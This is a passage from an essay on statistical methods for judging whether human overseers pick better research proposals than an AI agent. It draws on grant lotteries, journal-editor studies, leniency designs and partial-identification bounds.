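The cost depends mainly on how long a project takes. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, five agents worked for up to 48 hours on each fault and produced roughly 150 scored methods. Each method took about 1.6 hours of an agent's time, including half an hour of training, and model fees were about $4 an hour. Si and colleagues paid people $20 an hour for an average of 103 hours, plus a $600 bonus and $50 for each of about four reviews, so a project cost around $2,860, excluding computing costs.

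| Type of project | 50% against 45% (3,120 projects) | 50% against 30% (180 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hour training run | 5,000 agent-hours, $20,000 in model fees | 290 agent-hours, $1,200 in model fees |
| 103 hours of one researcher's time | 321,000 hours, $8.9 million | 18,500 hours, $0.5 million |
| Six months for a team of three | 4,680 person-years | 270 person-years |

The middle row's wage of $20 an hour is optimistic. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, and at that rate wages for the larger trial would total about $48 million. Fifty agents working at once could finish the same number of half-hour runs in a little over four days. Random overrides are therefore practical now for quick, automatically scored experiments, but a lab with months-long projects could detect only large differences.

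Grading projects on a scale can reduce the number needed, since a graded score gives more information than a pass or a fail. Stafford and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations would take 132 projects per group at 90% power, or 98 at 80% power. But the correlation that Si and colleagues found for human ideas suggests that high-scoring and low-scoring proposals differ by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and detecting that at 80% power would take about 250 projects per group.

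Time is a larger problem for research funders. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, a large British health funder enters 180 applications a year into the trial and funds one in five. The funder would need 7.3 years just to award enough grants, and the benefits to patients wouldn't be known until about year 17.

### What funders have found

Several research funders now award some grants by lottery, usually to be fair or to save reviewers' time. These lotteries also produce useful comparisons, though most can measure only the effect of funding, not how well reviewers choose proposals.

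New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced its Explorer Grants for unconventional health research in 2013. Under the council's *2024 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2023), staff confirm that a proposal is eligible, a committee checks that it fits the scheme, and the council then chooses at random among the proposals that pass. The scheme is still running, and the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) lists seven new winners, one of whom will receive $150,000 over two years for research on preventing HIV.

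Because the losers had passed the same checks, the lottery amounts to a randomised trial of funding. HERC, the health economics centre at Oxford University, reports that it was the first such trial. It covered 88 researchers over an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, and their work received 1.06 times as many citations. The uncertainty was large, and funding could have reduced the number of papers by a third or raised it by 39%. The estimates fit the earlier finding that narrowly winning a grant has little effect on a scientist's papers, but 88 people are too few to confirm it.

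The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, is running a larger test. Since 2022 it has awarded its Small Research Grants by lottery among the roughly 60% of applications that meet a quality threshold. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports over 1,100 applications in the latest round, so about 660 would have entered the draw. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and it didn't yet have enough data on the research.

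Before the lottery, the scheme attracted only about 600 applications. If the lottery caused some of the growth in applications since then, it changed the pool that reviewers chose from. A research agent might also change what it proposes once it learns that a rejected idea could still go ahead. A lab can prevent this by not training the agent on the trial's results until the trial is over.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance more sparingly. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that combines a statistical ranking of proposals with a lottery for the middle group, which is good but not outstanding. According to Mutz and colleagues, the foundation first tried a lottery in a scheme for doctoral researchers and in 2021 allowed one in all its schemes. Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress*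 explains that the foundation draws lots where peer review reaches its limits. This kind of lottery can show what funding does for proposals near the funding line, but not for clear winners or clear rejections.

The Volkswagen Foundation came closest to a random override, because it gave the same type of grant to the jury's choices and to proposals picked by lot. Its "Experiment!" programme offered up to €120,000 for risky ideas, and the jury didn't know who had written them. In the 2017 round, the foundation received 594 applications and shortlisted 119. The jury approved 17 directly, and 85 went into the lottery.

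Across the lottery years, 60% of the projects in each group produced publications, and Knoke reports that the number of patent applications didn't differ either. These results are encouraging for the lottery, but the foundation funded only 117 projects from 2017 to 2021, about half by each route. With groups this small, equal rates of 60% are compatible with a true difference of about 18 points in either direction. Mutz and colleagues also suspect that 30 to 40 grants a year are too few for reliable analysis.

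The drum also contained the jury's own choices, so the lottery group represents all the eligible proposals, not just the rejected ones. If the jury's 17 choices were among the 85 in the drum, they made up a fifth of it. A 5-point lead for the jury's choices over the rejected proposals would look like a 4-point lead over the lottery group. An AI lab can avoid this by drawing only from the rejected proposals.

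A lottery gives an equal chance only to the proposals that reach it. Since 2023, Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) has been able to draw lots among strong proposals just below its top band. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) examined whether this reduced differences in success between groups of applicants, such as men and women. The effect was small and often not statistically significant, because the lottery couldn't undo any bias in how reviewers had sorted proposals into bands. Similarly, if staff discard most of an AI's ideas before the overseer sees them, randomly overriding the overseer's decisions can't show whether the discarded ideas were any good.

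NERC also simulated what other lotteries would have done with the same applications, which Stafford and colleagues call a shadow experiment. An AI lab could do the same with last year's rejected proposals to see how many staff an override would need and how many proposals it would have to exclude. A simulated draw can't show how the research would have turned out.

### Does it waste resources on weak ideas?

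At a 2022 Volkswagen Foundation conference, critics objected that scientific quality must be the main reason for funding research. An overseer could similarly ask why a lab should spend money on proposals an expert has already rejected.

The number of successes lost to random overrides depends on how well the overseer chooses proposals, which is what the lab is trying to find out. Suppose each override makes the lab run a rejected proposal in place of an approved one. If approved proposals succeed 50% of the time and rejected ones 45%, the lab will lose an average of one success for every 20 overrides. If rejected proposals succeed only 30% of the time, it will lose an average of four.

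A full trial would lose more successes. Detecting a 20-point difference takes 90 overrides and would lose 18 successes, while detecting a 5-point difference takes 1,560 overrides and would lose 78. For slow projects, the larger trial probably isn't worth it. A lab could instead run a smaller one that can rule out a large advantage for the overseer, but not a small one. It can also give the weakest proposals low odds of being chosen, as described above.

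A more general reason to keep trying some rejected ideas comes from *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020), which analyses a simplified case where a decision maker learns an option's outcome only by accepting it. If the aim is the best average result over an unlimited future, the best policy always keeps some chance of acceptance, however bad the results so far, because otherwise a run of bad luck could end the experiment permanently. A real lab with a deadline has less to gain from what it learns, so the result supports a small permanent override budget better than a large one.

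### When projects share staff

Overrides can take good people away from approved projects. Suppose this lowers every project's chance of success by 5 points, so that approved proposals succeed 45% of the time and rejected ones 40%. The gap between them is still 5 points, but both rates are lower than they would be in normal conditions. The comparison becomes unfair if one group gets the experienced staff and the other gets whoever is free.

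The lab can solve most of this by reserving a fixed group of staff for the trial and assigning them by lot. If projects still affect one another, the lab can randomise whole months instead of single proposals. It would run only approved projects in some months, include overrides in others, and compare the total output. Each month then counts as one observation, however many projects it contains, so this works best with very short projects. The lab would also have to leave enough time between months for unfinished work from one to stop affecting the next.

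### From small tests to large projects

Half-hour experiments are small enough for a proper trial, but their results may not apply to projects that take six months. For instance, a small test would never show whether an overseer is good at spotting ideas that need a great deal of computing power.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, the methods that agents found still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones they were developed for. This is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues tested only methods that had already succeeded on a small scale. An idea that fails on a small model but works on a large one would have been discarded before that test.

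A lab can look for such ideas by also running at full scale some projects that failed the small test. For example, it could promote every project that passes and a random 10% of those that fail, using the same rule for approved and rejected proposals. Each promoted failure would then count ten times, by the same weighting as before. If the overseer's choices do better at full scale than in the small tests, the lab will have found that the overseer has a skill the small tests don't measure.

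### The proposals that nobody can run

The trial can't measure the outcomes of proposals excluded as unsafe, since they have no chance of selection and weighting can't correct for this. The exact estimates in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* require strict overlap, which means every kind of case must have some chance of showing its outcome. When a lab deliberately breaks this condition by excluding proposals, it can only give a range for their outcomes.

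Suppose, as before, that 10 of the 100 rejected proposals were rejected as dangerous and that the other 90 would succeed 40% of the time with backing. The success rate for all 100 would be 36% if the 10 dangerous proposals all failed and 46% if they all succeeded. The approved proposals lead the 90 eligible ones by 10 points, but their lead over all 100 could be anywhere from 4 to 14 points.

That range covers only scientific success, not the harm the dangerous proposals might have done. An AI could beat its overseer on every eligible proposal and still be a bad judge of which experiments are safe, so a good result in the trial is no reason to let it make safety decisions. The trial also cannot show whether the overseer is too cautious. The lab could test a milder version of an excluded idea, say in a sealed simulation, but the result would apply only to the milder version.

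## How can existing records be corrected without a trial?

A lab that has already run its projects can no longer choose at random among the proposals it rejected, but analysts can still use its budgets, scores, dates and results in several ways. Each method relies on an assumption in place of random selection, and some of the most natural corrections make the comparison worse.

In the example of 100 approved and 100 rejected proposals, the recorded success rate is 50% for the approved proposals and 15% for the rejected ones, a gap of 35 points. If every proposal had full backing, 45% of the rejected ones would succeed, and the gap would be 5 points. The aim of the correction is to estimate that 5-point gap from the existing record.

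### Comparing projects with equal budgets

Comparing only approved and rejected projects that had the same budget and staff is probably not a fair test, because the projects are likely to differ in more than whether the overseer approved them. A large budget is normally a result of approval, so a rejected project that has one is an exception. Somebody probably funded it because the idea looked promising.

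Suppose the overseer has no skill at choosing, so strong and weak ideas are equally common among the approved and the rejected proposals. With a large budget, strong ideas succeed 70% of the time and weak ones 30%. With a small budget, the rates are 30% and 10%. All the approved projects get large budgets. So do 20 of the rejected ones, 15 strong and 5 weak, because colleagues with spare money choose to fund them.

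| | Strong ideas | Weak ideas | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, large budget | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Rejected, large budget | 15 | 5 | 60% |
| Rejected, small budget | 35 | 45 | 19% |
| All rejected | 50 | 50 | 27% |

Approved projects are 23 points ahead overall, but 10 points behind among projects with large budgets. The ideas were equally good, so holding the budget fixed replaces a bias in the overseer's favour with a bias against the overseer.

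Statisticians call this **collider bias**, and it arises when an analyst holds fixed something with two causes. Here the analyst holds budget fixed, and its causes are approval and hidden quality. A rejected project with a large budget didn't get the money through approval, so quality is a more likely explanation. The bias can also run the other way. If managers send spare staff to rescue projects in trouble, the well-staffed rejected projects will be weaker than usual.

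Early success attracts money, so a project's final budget is partly a result of the success it is supposed to explain. An analyst can use the starting budget instead, but in many labs nearly every approved project starts with a large budget and nearly every rejected project with a small one, which leaves few approved and rejected projects with similar budgets to compare. Even those projects may still differ in how much patience and expert attention they receive and how they are graded.

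It is safer to control only for things already fixed when the overseer decided, such as the topic, the expected cost or the AI's own score for the proposal. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025), a guide to studies that exploit differences between decision-makers, applies the same rule to optional controls, which should describe a case as it was before any decision-maker received it.

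Such information can help predict how rejected proposals would have done with backing. Suppose that approved proposals with a high AI score succeeded 55% of the time and those with a low score 30%. If 60 of the rejected proposals had high scores and 40 had low ones, the analyst would expect 33 successes from the first group and 12 from the second, for a total of 45 out of 100, which is correct in this case.

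Like any estimate for untried proposals, this works only if the overseer could see nothing that the score missed. If the overseer did notice other signs of a good idea, the rejected proposals would do worse than predicted, and the analyst would underrate the overseer because the method measures only judgement that is already in the records.

### Dividing success by cost

Another common correction is to count successes per dollar or per hour of computing. This adjusts for the larger budgets of approved projects, but it is fair only if doubling a project's budget doubles its chance of success. Usually the chance less than doubles, because early spending achieves more than later spending.

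For example, take a single idea that has an independent 20% chance of working each time a team tries it.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 49% | 16 |
| 10 | 89% | 9 |

The idea is the same in every row, but it looks more than twice as good with one attempt as with ten. Dividing by cost therefore favours projects with small budgets, and most rejected proposals that get run have small budgets.

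The error can reverse the ranking. If an approved project in the main example costs four times as much as a rejected one run on leftover resources, the approved group produces 12.5 successes per 100 units of cost and the rejected group produces 15. The rejected proposals then look like better value, although the approved ones would have done better both with backing and without it. If approved projects cost only three times as much, the figures are 16.7 and 15, and the approved proposals look like better value. The ranking therefore depends on how much backing costs, which has no bearing on which proposals were better.

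Some research works in the opposite way. A method that works only on large models has no successes until the budget is big enough, so measuring successes per dollar would favour projects that passed that threshold. An analyst who knew how success rises with budget could adjust for this. To learn that relationship, the lab would need projects whose budgets differed for reasons unrelated to their promise, such as a chip shortage in one month.

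The ratio describes what the lab got for the money it spent on each group. It can't show what would happen if the lab moved money from one group to the other, because that depends on what additional money would produce.

### Near-ties at the approval line

Some overseers score every proposal and approve those above a certain line. An analyst can then compare near-ties on either side of it, as in the studies of Dutch and American scientists who narrowly won or lost a grant. Economists call this a **regression discontinuity design**. If s is the score and c is the line, it estimates

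E[Y(1) − Y(0) | s = c],

which is the average approval effect for a proposal exactly on the line.

The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the pass mark and that nobody adjusts scores to lift a proposal over it. An overseer who knows that the pass mark is 70 may raise a favourite from 69 to 70. The proposals just above the pass mark would then include the favourites, and the success of that group would partly reflect whatever the overseer saw in them. Labs can guard against this by finalising all the scores before they decide how many projects to fund.

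A lab also needs enough proposals that scored close to the approval line. Detecting an effect that raises success from 20% to 50% takes about 36 projects on each side of the line. If a tenth of all proposals fall just above it and a tenth just below, the lab needs about 360 scored proposals. Including scores further from the line would add projects, but those on opposite sides would be less alike.

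As in the grant studies, the bigger limitation is that comparing near-ties can't show how clearly rejected proposals would have done with backing. The comparison also doesn't measure the overseer's skill, because it includes only proposals that the overseer rated about equally.

To estimate the overseer's overall lead from the approval effect at the line, an analyst has to assume how much backing would have helped the proposals further below it. Suppose 20 of the 100 rejected proposals are near misses, which backing would help by 30 points, and the other 80 are clear rejections. With equal backing, the overseer's lead would be the recorded 35 points minus the average effect that backing would have had across all 100 rejected proposals.

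| Effect of backing on clear rejections | Average effect on all rejected proposals | Overseer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| 30 points | 30 points | 5 points |
| 40 points | 38 points | −3 points |

The near-ties would look the same in all three cases. So even a perfectly measured effect of 30 points at the approval line could occur with an excellent overseer or with one who picked slightly worse proposals than they rejected.

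### Lenient and strict overseers

When several people review proposals, some approve more often than others, so a borderline proposal may go ahead only because it reached a lenient overseer. If proposals reach overseers more or less at random, this can substitute for deciding borderline proposals by lottery.

The US patent office provides a real example. As Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain, it sorts applications by technology and sends each to a group of specialist examiners. Within a group, the choice of examiner is effectively random, but some examiners grant more patents than others. Start-ups that received a patent because they were assigned a more lenient examiner later applied for more patents, obtained more and received more citations, although the size of the effect depended on the statistical method. Approval itself therefore improved a firm's later record, whatever the merit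 of the original invention.

Suppose two overseers are each randomly assigned 100 proposals. The lenient one approves 60 and the strict one 40. Both would approve the same best 40 and reject the same worst 40, so they disagree only about the 20 in between.

| | Both approve (40) | Only the lenient one approves (20) | Both reject (40) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes under the lenient overseer | 24 | 10 | 4 | 38 |
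| Successes under the strict overseer | 24 | 4 | 4 | 32 |

An analyst sees only the totals for each overseer's approved and rejected proposals. The lenient overseer approved 20 more proposals and had 6 more successes, so the approval effect on the disputed ones is

(38% − 32%) / (60% − 40%) = 30 points.

The same records also contain some information about skill. The lenient overseer's approved projects produced 34 successes and the strict overseer's produced 24, so the 20 extra approvals added 10 successes, a rate of 50%. Proposals that both overseers approved succeeded 60% of the time, so they did 10 points better than the disputed ones when both had backing. The 40 proposals that both overseers rejected never had backing, so this method can't show how backing would have affected their success either.

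The method also requires overseers to influence results only by approving or rejecting proposals. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think this is reasonable for patent examiners unless the examiners also do something else, such as advise firms. Research overseers routinely give advice. Suppose the lenient overseer's comments raise the success rate of every proposal by 3 points. The difference in total success becomes 9 points, and dividing it by the 20-point difference in approvals gives an approval effect of 45 points instead of 30. Because the overseers differ on only a fifth of the proposals, the formula multiplies any such error by five.

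A further assumption, called **monotonicity**, is that the lenient overseer would approve everything the strict one would. This fails if the overseers have different tastes. Suppose only the lenient overseer would approve 30 applied projects, and backing raises their success rate by 20 percentage points. Only the strict overseer would approve 10 theoretical projects, and backing raises their success rate by 50 points. Compared with the strict overseer, the lenient one gains 6 successes from the applied projects but loses 5 from the theoretical ones. Dividing the net gain of 1 by the 20 extra approvals gives an estimated effect of 5 points, far below the true effect for either kind of project. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show how to test a weaker version of the assumption, which has to hold only on average across decision-makers.

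Leniency is difficult to measure when there are many overseers with few decisions each. If an overseer has judged only five proposals, approving one raises their approval rate by 20 points. An excellent proposal would then make its own overseer look lenient, and its hidden quality would again bias the comparison, which the method was supposed to prevent. Researchers usually test for this problem with the F statistic, which measures how strongly the choice of overseer predicts approval. With an average F of 10, roughly a tenth of the bias in the uncorrected comparison remains. To address this, researchers can calculate each overseer's leniency from their decisions on other proposals and compare them only with overseers who could have received the same proposal.

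### Do citations vindicate journal editors?

Journal editors, like research overseers, may inflate the apparent success of the work they approve. Accepted papers get more citations than rejected ones, but appearing in a leading journal may itself attract citations. Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, studied about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. They could also track the rejected papers, because Google Scholar counts citations to papers published anywhere and to unpublished ones.

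At these journals, an editor first decides whether to reject a paper at once or send it to referees. After reading the referees' reports, the editor rejects the paper or invites the author to revise it. Most papers sent back for revision are eventually published, about 90% at one journal and 75% at another.

Citations seemed to support the editors' decisions. Editors followed the referees closely, and papers that the referees liked received many more citations. Among papers with similar reports, those that editors invited were also cited more than those they rejected. Card and DellaVigna estimated a correlation of about 0.2 between editors' private impressions of papers and later citations. They acknowledged that publication can raise citations directly, but the equation behind this estimate had no separate term for that effect, so any boost from an invitation would have counted as good judgement.

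They later added such a term and used differences in editors' leniency to estimate it. Card, DellaVigna and colleagues (2018), in *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?*, applied the same method to the same four journals, using 15,147 papers that had gone to at least two referees. The method has two equations. The first predicts the editor's decision:

P(R = 1) = Φ(a·x + b·L).

R is 1 if the editor invites a revision and 0 if not. x is everything recorded about the paper, including the referees' recommendations, its field and its authors' earlier publications. L is the editor's leniency, measured as the share of the other papers they handled for which they invited a revision. The function Φ comes from the bell curve and turns the sum into a probability.

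The second equation predicts citations:

C = c·x + d·R + k·r + error.

C is the number of citations on a scale close to a logarithm, so a difference of 0.1 means about 10% more citations. The number d is the direct effect of an invitation. The correction term k·r, which economists call a **control function**, represents what the editor knew that the records leave out.

r measures how surprising the decision was. If z is the sum inside the first equation and φ is the height of the bell curve, r is φ(z)/Φ(z) for an invited paper and −φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) for a rejected one. If a paper had a 90% chance of being invited and was, r is only 0.2, because the referees' reports already explain the invitation. If its chance was 10%, r is about 1.75, since the editor must have seen something the referees missed. If surprising choices later collect more citations than the records predict, k will be positive,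 which means the editor's private judgement had some value.

The editor's leniency, L, helps separate the editor's private judgement from the direct effect of an invitation. Without it, the separation would rest only on the assumed bell-curve shape. If one editor invites 10 percentage points more papers than another, a borderline paper with a 50% chance of an invitation from the stricter editor would have about a 63% chance with the more lenient one. The extra papers are invited because of the editor they happened to reach, so if they also gain citations, the invitation is the likely cause.

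Card and colleagues estimated a direct effect of 0.06, or about 6% more citations, with a standard error of 0.14. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 19% fewer citations to 40% more. The estimate for k was 0.32, clearly above zero. Among papers with an even chance of an invitation, these estimates imply that invited papers get about 77% more citations than rejected ones, and that nearly all of the difference comes from the editor's judgement.

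The data are clear evidence that invited papers do better, but much weaker evidence of why. Two variants of the model let the referees' recommendations count for more at some journals and in some fields than in others. In these variants, the direct effect rose to 0.21 and 0.24, and k fell to 0.23 and 0.21. The gap for an even-chance paper hardly changed, at about 0.58 on the log scale in both variants compared with 0.57 in the main model. But the direct effect makes up about 40% of the gap in the second variant, compared with a tenth in the main model.

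There is also reason to expect a larger direct effect in the long run, because many recent papers had hardly had time to benefit from publication when their citations were counted in 2015. The sample included submissions up to 2013, and the papers these journals accepted took an average of 634 days from submission to acceptance.

Estimates can be imprecise even with tens of thousands of papers. Card and colleagues used all 29,890 submissions to study the earlier stage, when editors decide whether to send a paper to referees. They estimated that passing this stage directly raised citations by about half, but the plausible range ran from a 15% decrease to a 166% increase.

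Comparisons among rejected papers avoid much of this difficulty. Card and DellaVigna found that papers rejected after review received about 80% more citations on average than papers rejected without review. None of these papers appeared in the journal that had rejected them, so its prestige can't explain the difference. Referees' comments could explain some of it, if authors used them to improve their papers. In *Understanding Expert Choices Using Decision Time* (2024), Card, DellaVigna and colleagues found that, among rejected papers, an extra 100 days before the decision was associated with about 38% more citations, presumably because editors rejected the weakest papers quickly.

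A lab could compare its rejected proposals with one another, provided that they were all carried out with similar leftover resources. If those the overseer hesitated over did better than those dismissed at once, the overseer can probably tell better proposals from worse ones. This comparison doesn't require guessing how much backing helps, but it only tests how the overseer ranks rejected proposals, not how good the approved ones were.

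### What an AI lab would need

To learn from differences between its overseers, a lab needs several with clearly different approval rates, and it needs to assign proposals to them almost at random. If the lenient overseer receives the best proposals because everybody knows who approves the most, the lab can't conclude anything from higher success under that overseer. Assignment by rota within each research area would be enough and would take almost no effort. The AI system shouldn't be able to choose its overseer or resubmit a rejected proposal to a different one.

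The lab must also record results for rejected proposals, using the same tests and deadline as for approved ones. Journals can get results for rejected papers from Google Scholar, but an AI lab has to arrange to collect its own. The lab should also keep advice separate from approval, for instance by having someone other than the deciding overseer comment on every proposal. Otherwise it can't distinguish the effect of a lenient overseer's approvals from the effect of a helpful overseer's suggestions.

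The hardest requirement to meet is the number of proposals. In the example of the two overseers, a 30-point approval effect produces only a 6-point difference in success rates, 38% versus 32%. Detecting that difference would take about 990 proposals per overseer, whereas fewer than 40 per group could be enough to detect the 30-point effect with a random override. Labs that run thousands of short automated experiments could collect enough proposals, but a lab with 50 large projects a year could not.

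The journal estimates don't apply well to AI labs. A rejected economics paper is already written, and its author can send it to another journal, so the direct effect of an invitation is mostly the effect of publishing in one journal rather than another. A rejected AI proposal usually can't be submitted elsewhere, so the direct effect of approval is probably much larger in an AI lab.

### A range instead of a single answer

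An analyst who trusts none of these assumptions can still work out which answers the record rules out. In the main example, we don't know how often the rejected proposals would have succeeded with backing. The overseer's choices are 50 points better if none would have succeeded, and 50 points worse if all would have. Without further assumptions, the record of 50% and 15% therefore shows only that the overseer's lead with equal backing is between −50 and +50 points.

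Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, showed how to narrow such ranges without assuming anything about how people chose who would get a treatment. For each case, we keep every possible response that fits both the observed result and a stated assumption, and then we add up the cases. The assumption here could be that backing never hurts, or Y(1) ≥ Y(0) for every proposal. The 15 rejected proposals that succeeded without backing would then have succeeded with it too, while the other 85 might or might not have. Between 15% and 100% of the rejected proposals would therefore have succeeded with backing, so the overseer's lead is between −50 and +35 points.

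This rules out the possibilities most favorable to the overseer, so the true gap is at most the recorded 35 points. It could still be positive or negative.

To learn more, the lab has to put bounds on how much backing could have helped. Let G be the recorded gap in success between approved and rejected proposals, and let e be how much approval would have helped the rejected proposals on average. If the rejected proposals had received the same backing, the gap would have been G − e. If e is between m and M, that gap is between G − M and G − m.

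| Assumption about backing | Rejected proposals' success rate with backing | Overseer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −50 to +50 points |
| It never hurts | 15% to 100% | −50 to +35 points |
| It never hurts and adds at most 50 points | 15% to 65% | −15 to +35 points |
| It never hurts and adds at most 35 points | 15% to 50% | 0 to +35 points |
| It never hurts and adds at most 30 points | 15% to 45% | +5 to +35 points |
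| It adds between 20 and 40 points | 35% to 55% | −5 to +15 points |

This kind of **sensitivity analysis** shows how strong an assumption the overseer's defenders need. The recorded gap is 35 points, so they can say the overseer picked better proposals only if backing would have added less than 35 points to the rejected ones. Someone who thinks backing could easily add 40 points should regard the question as open.

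The lab has to base the limit on evidence other than the two success rates. Near-ties or differences between overseers can suggest a limit for borderline proposals, though clear rejections may differ. Overriding a small random share of decisions would give better evidence. The lab should also choose the limit before it looks at the results, because anyone who knows the recorded gap can pick a limit that gives the answer they want.

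Economists often also assume monotone treatment selection, which would be a mistake here. The lecture notes *Manski Bounds* describe this as assuming that people who receive more of a treatment would on average do at least as well as the others under any given treatment. In a lab, this would mean that the approved proposals were at least as good as the rejected ones. The range would narrow to between 0 and +35 points, but the lab would be assuming that the overseer chooses no worse than chance, which is part of what it wants to find out.

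The AI's own scores could be more useful. Instrumental-variable methods, such as comparing lenient and strict overseers, normally assume that every group would have the same average results if treated equally. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* discusses a weaker assumption, which allows these averages to differ as long as they move in only one direction from group to group. A lab could assume, for example, that if every proposal had backing, those with high AI scores would succeed at least as often as those with low scores.

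Suppose 100 of the 200 proposals have high scores. The overseer approves 80 of these, and 42 succeed. Of the 100 with low scores, the overseer approves 20, and 8 succeed. Even if all 20 rejected high-scoring proposals would have succeeded with backing, the high-scoring group would have had at most 62 successes. By assumption, the low-scoring group would have had no more than that. Eight of its successes are already recorded, so its 80 rejected proposals could have added at most 54. The 100 rejected proposals would therefore have had at most 74 successes, which raises the lower bound on the overseer's lead from −50 points to −24.

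Researchers introduce such assumptions in stages so that readers can see how each one affects the result. *The impact of the National School Lunch Program on child health*, for example, starts from worst-case bounds, allows for errors in the record of who took part, and then adds such assumptions to narrow the range.

Even mild assumptions can be wrong. Approval sometimes lowers measured success, for example when a lab tests approved projects more strictly. If approval could lower it by up to 5 points, the best case for the overseer would rise from +35 to +40 points. The assumption about AI scores is also doubtful, because expert scores for AI ideas correlated slightly negatively with the finished results in Si and colleagues' experiment.

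These ranges are also calculated as if the success rates of 50% and 15% were exact. With 100 proposals in each group, chance alone makes the recorded gap uncertain by about 12 points either way. So a range of +5 to +35 points would not be firm evidence that the overseer chose better than the AI, even if everyone accepted the 30-point limit on the effect of backing.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends on which records the lab kept and what it wants to know.

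| Method | Data it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing projects with equal budgets | Budgets that varied for reasons unrelated to a project's promise | Which group did better with the same money? |
| Controlling for what was known before the decision | Topics, expected costs and scores recorded in advance | How would the rejected proposals have done with backing, if the overseer saw nothing beyond these records? |
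| Dividing success by cost | The full cost of every project, including staff time | What did the lab get for its money from each group? |
| Comparing near-ties | Scores fixed in advance, a clear approval line and results on both sides of it | How much does approval change the result of a borderline proposal? |
| Comparing lenient and strict overseers | Many proposals, near-random assignment and results for rejected proposals | How much does approval change the result when overseers would disagree? |
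| Comparing quick and slow rejections | The stage or time of each rejection, and results under similar conditions | Can the overseer tell better from worse among the proposals they reject? |
| Bounds | Both success rates and a stated limit on the approval effect | Which values of the overseer's lead are still possible? |
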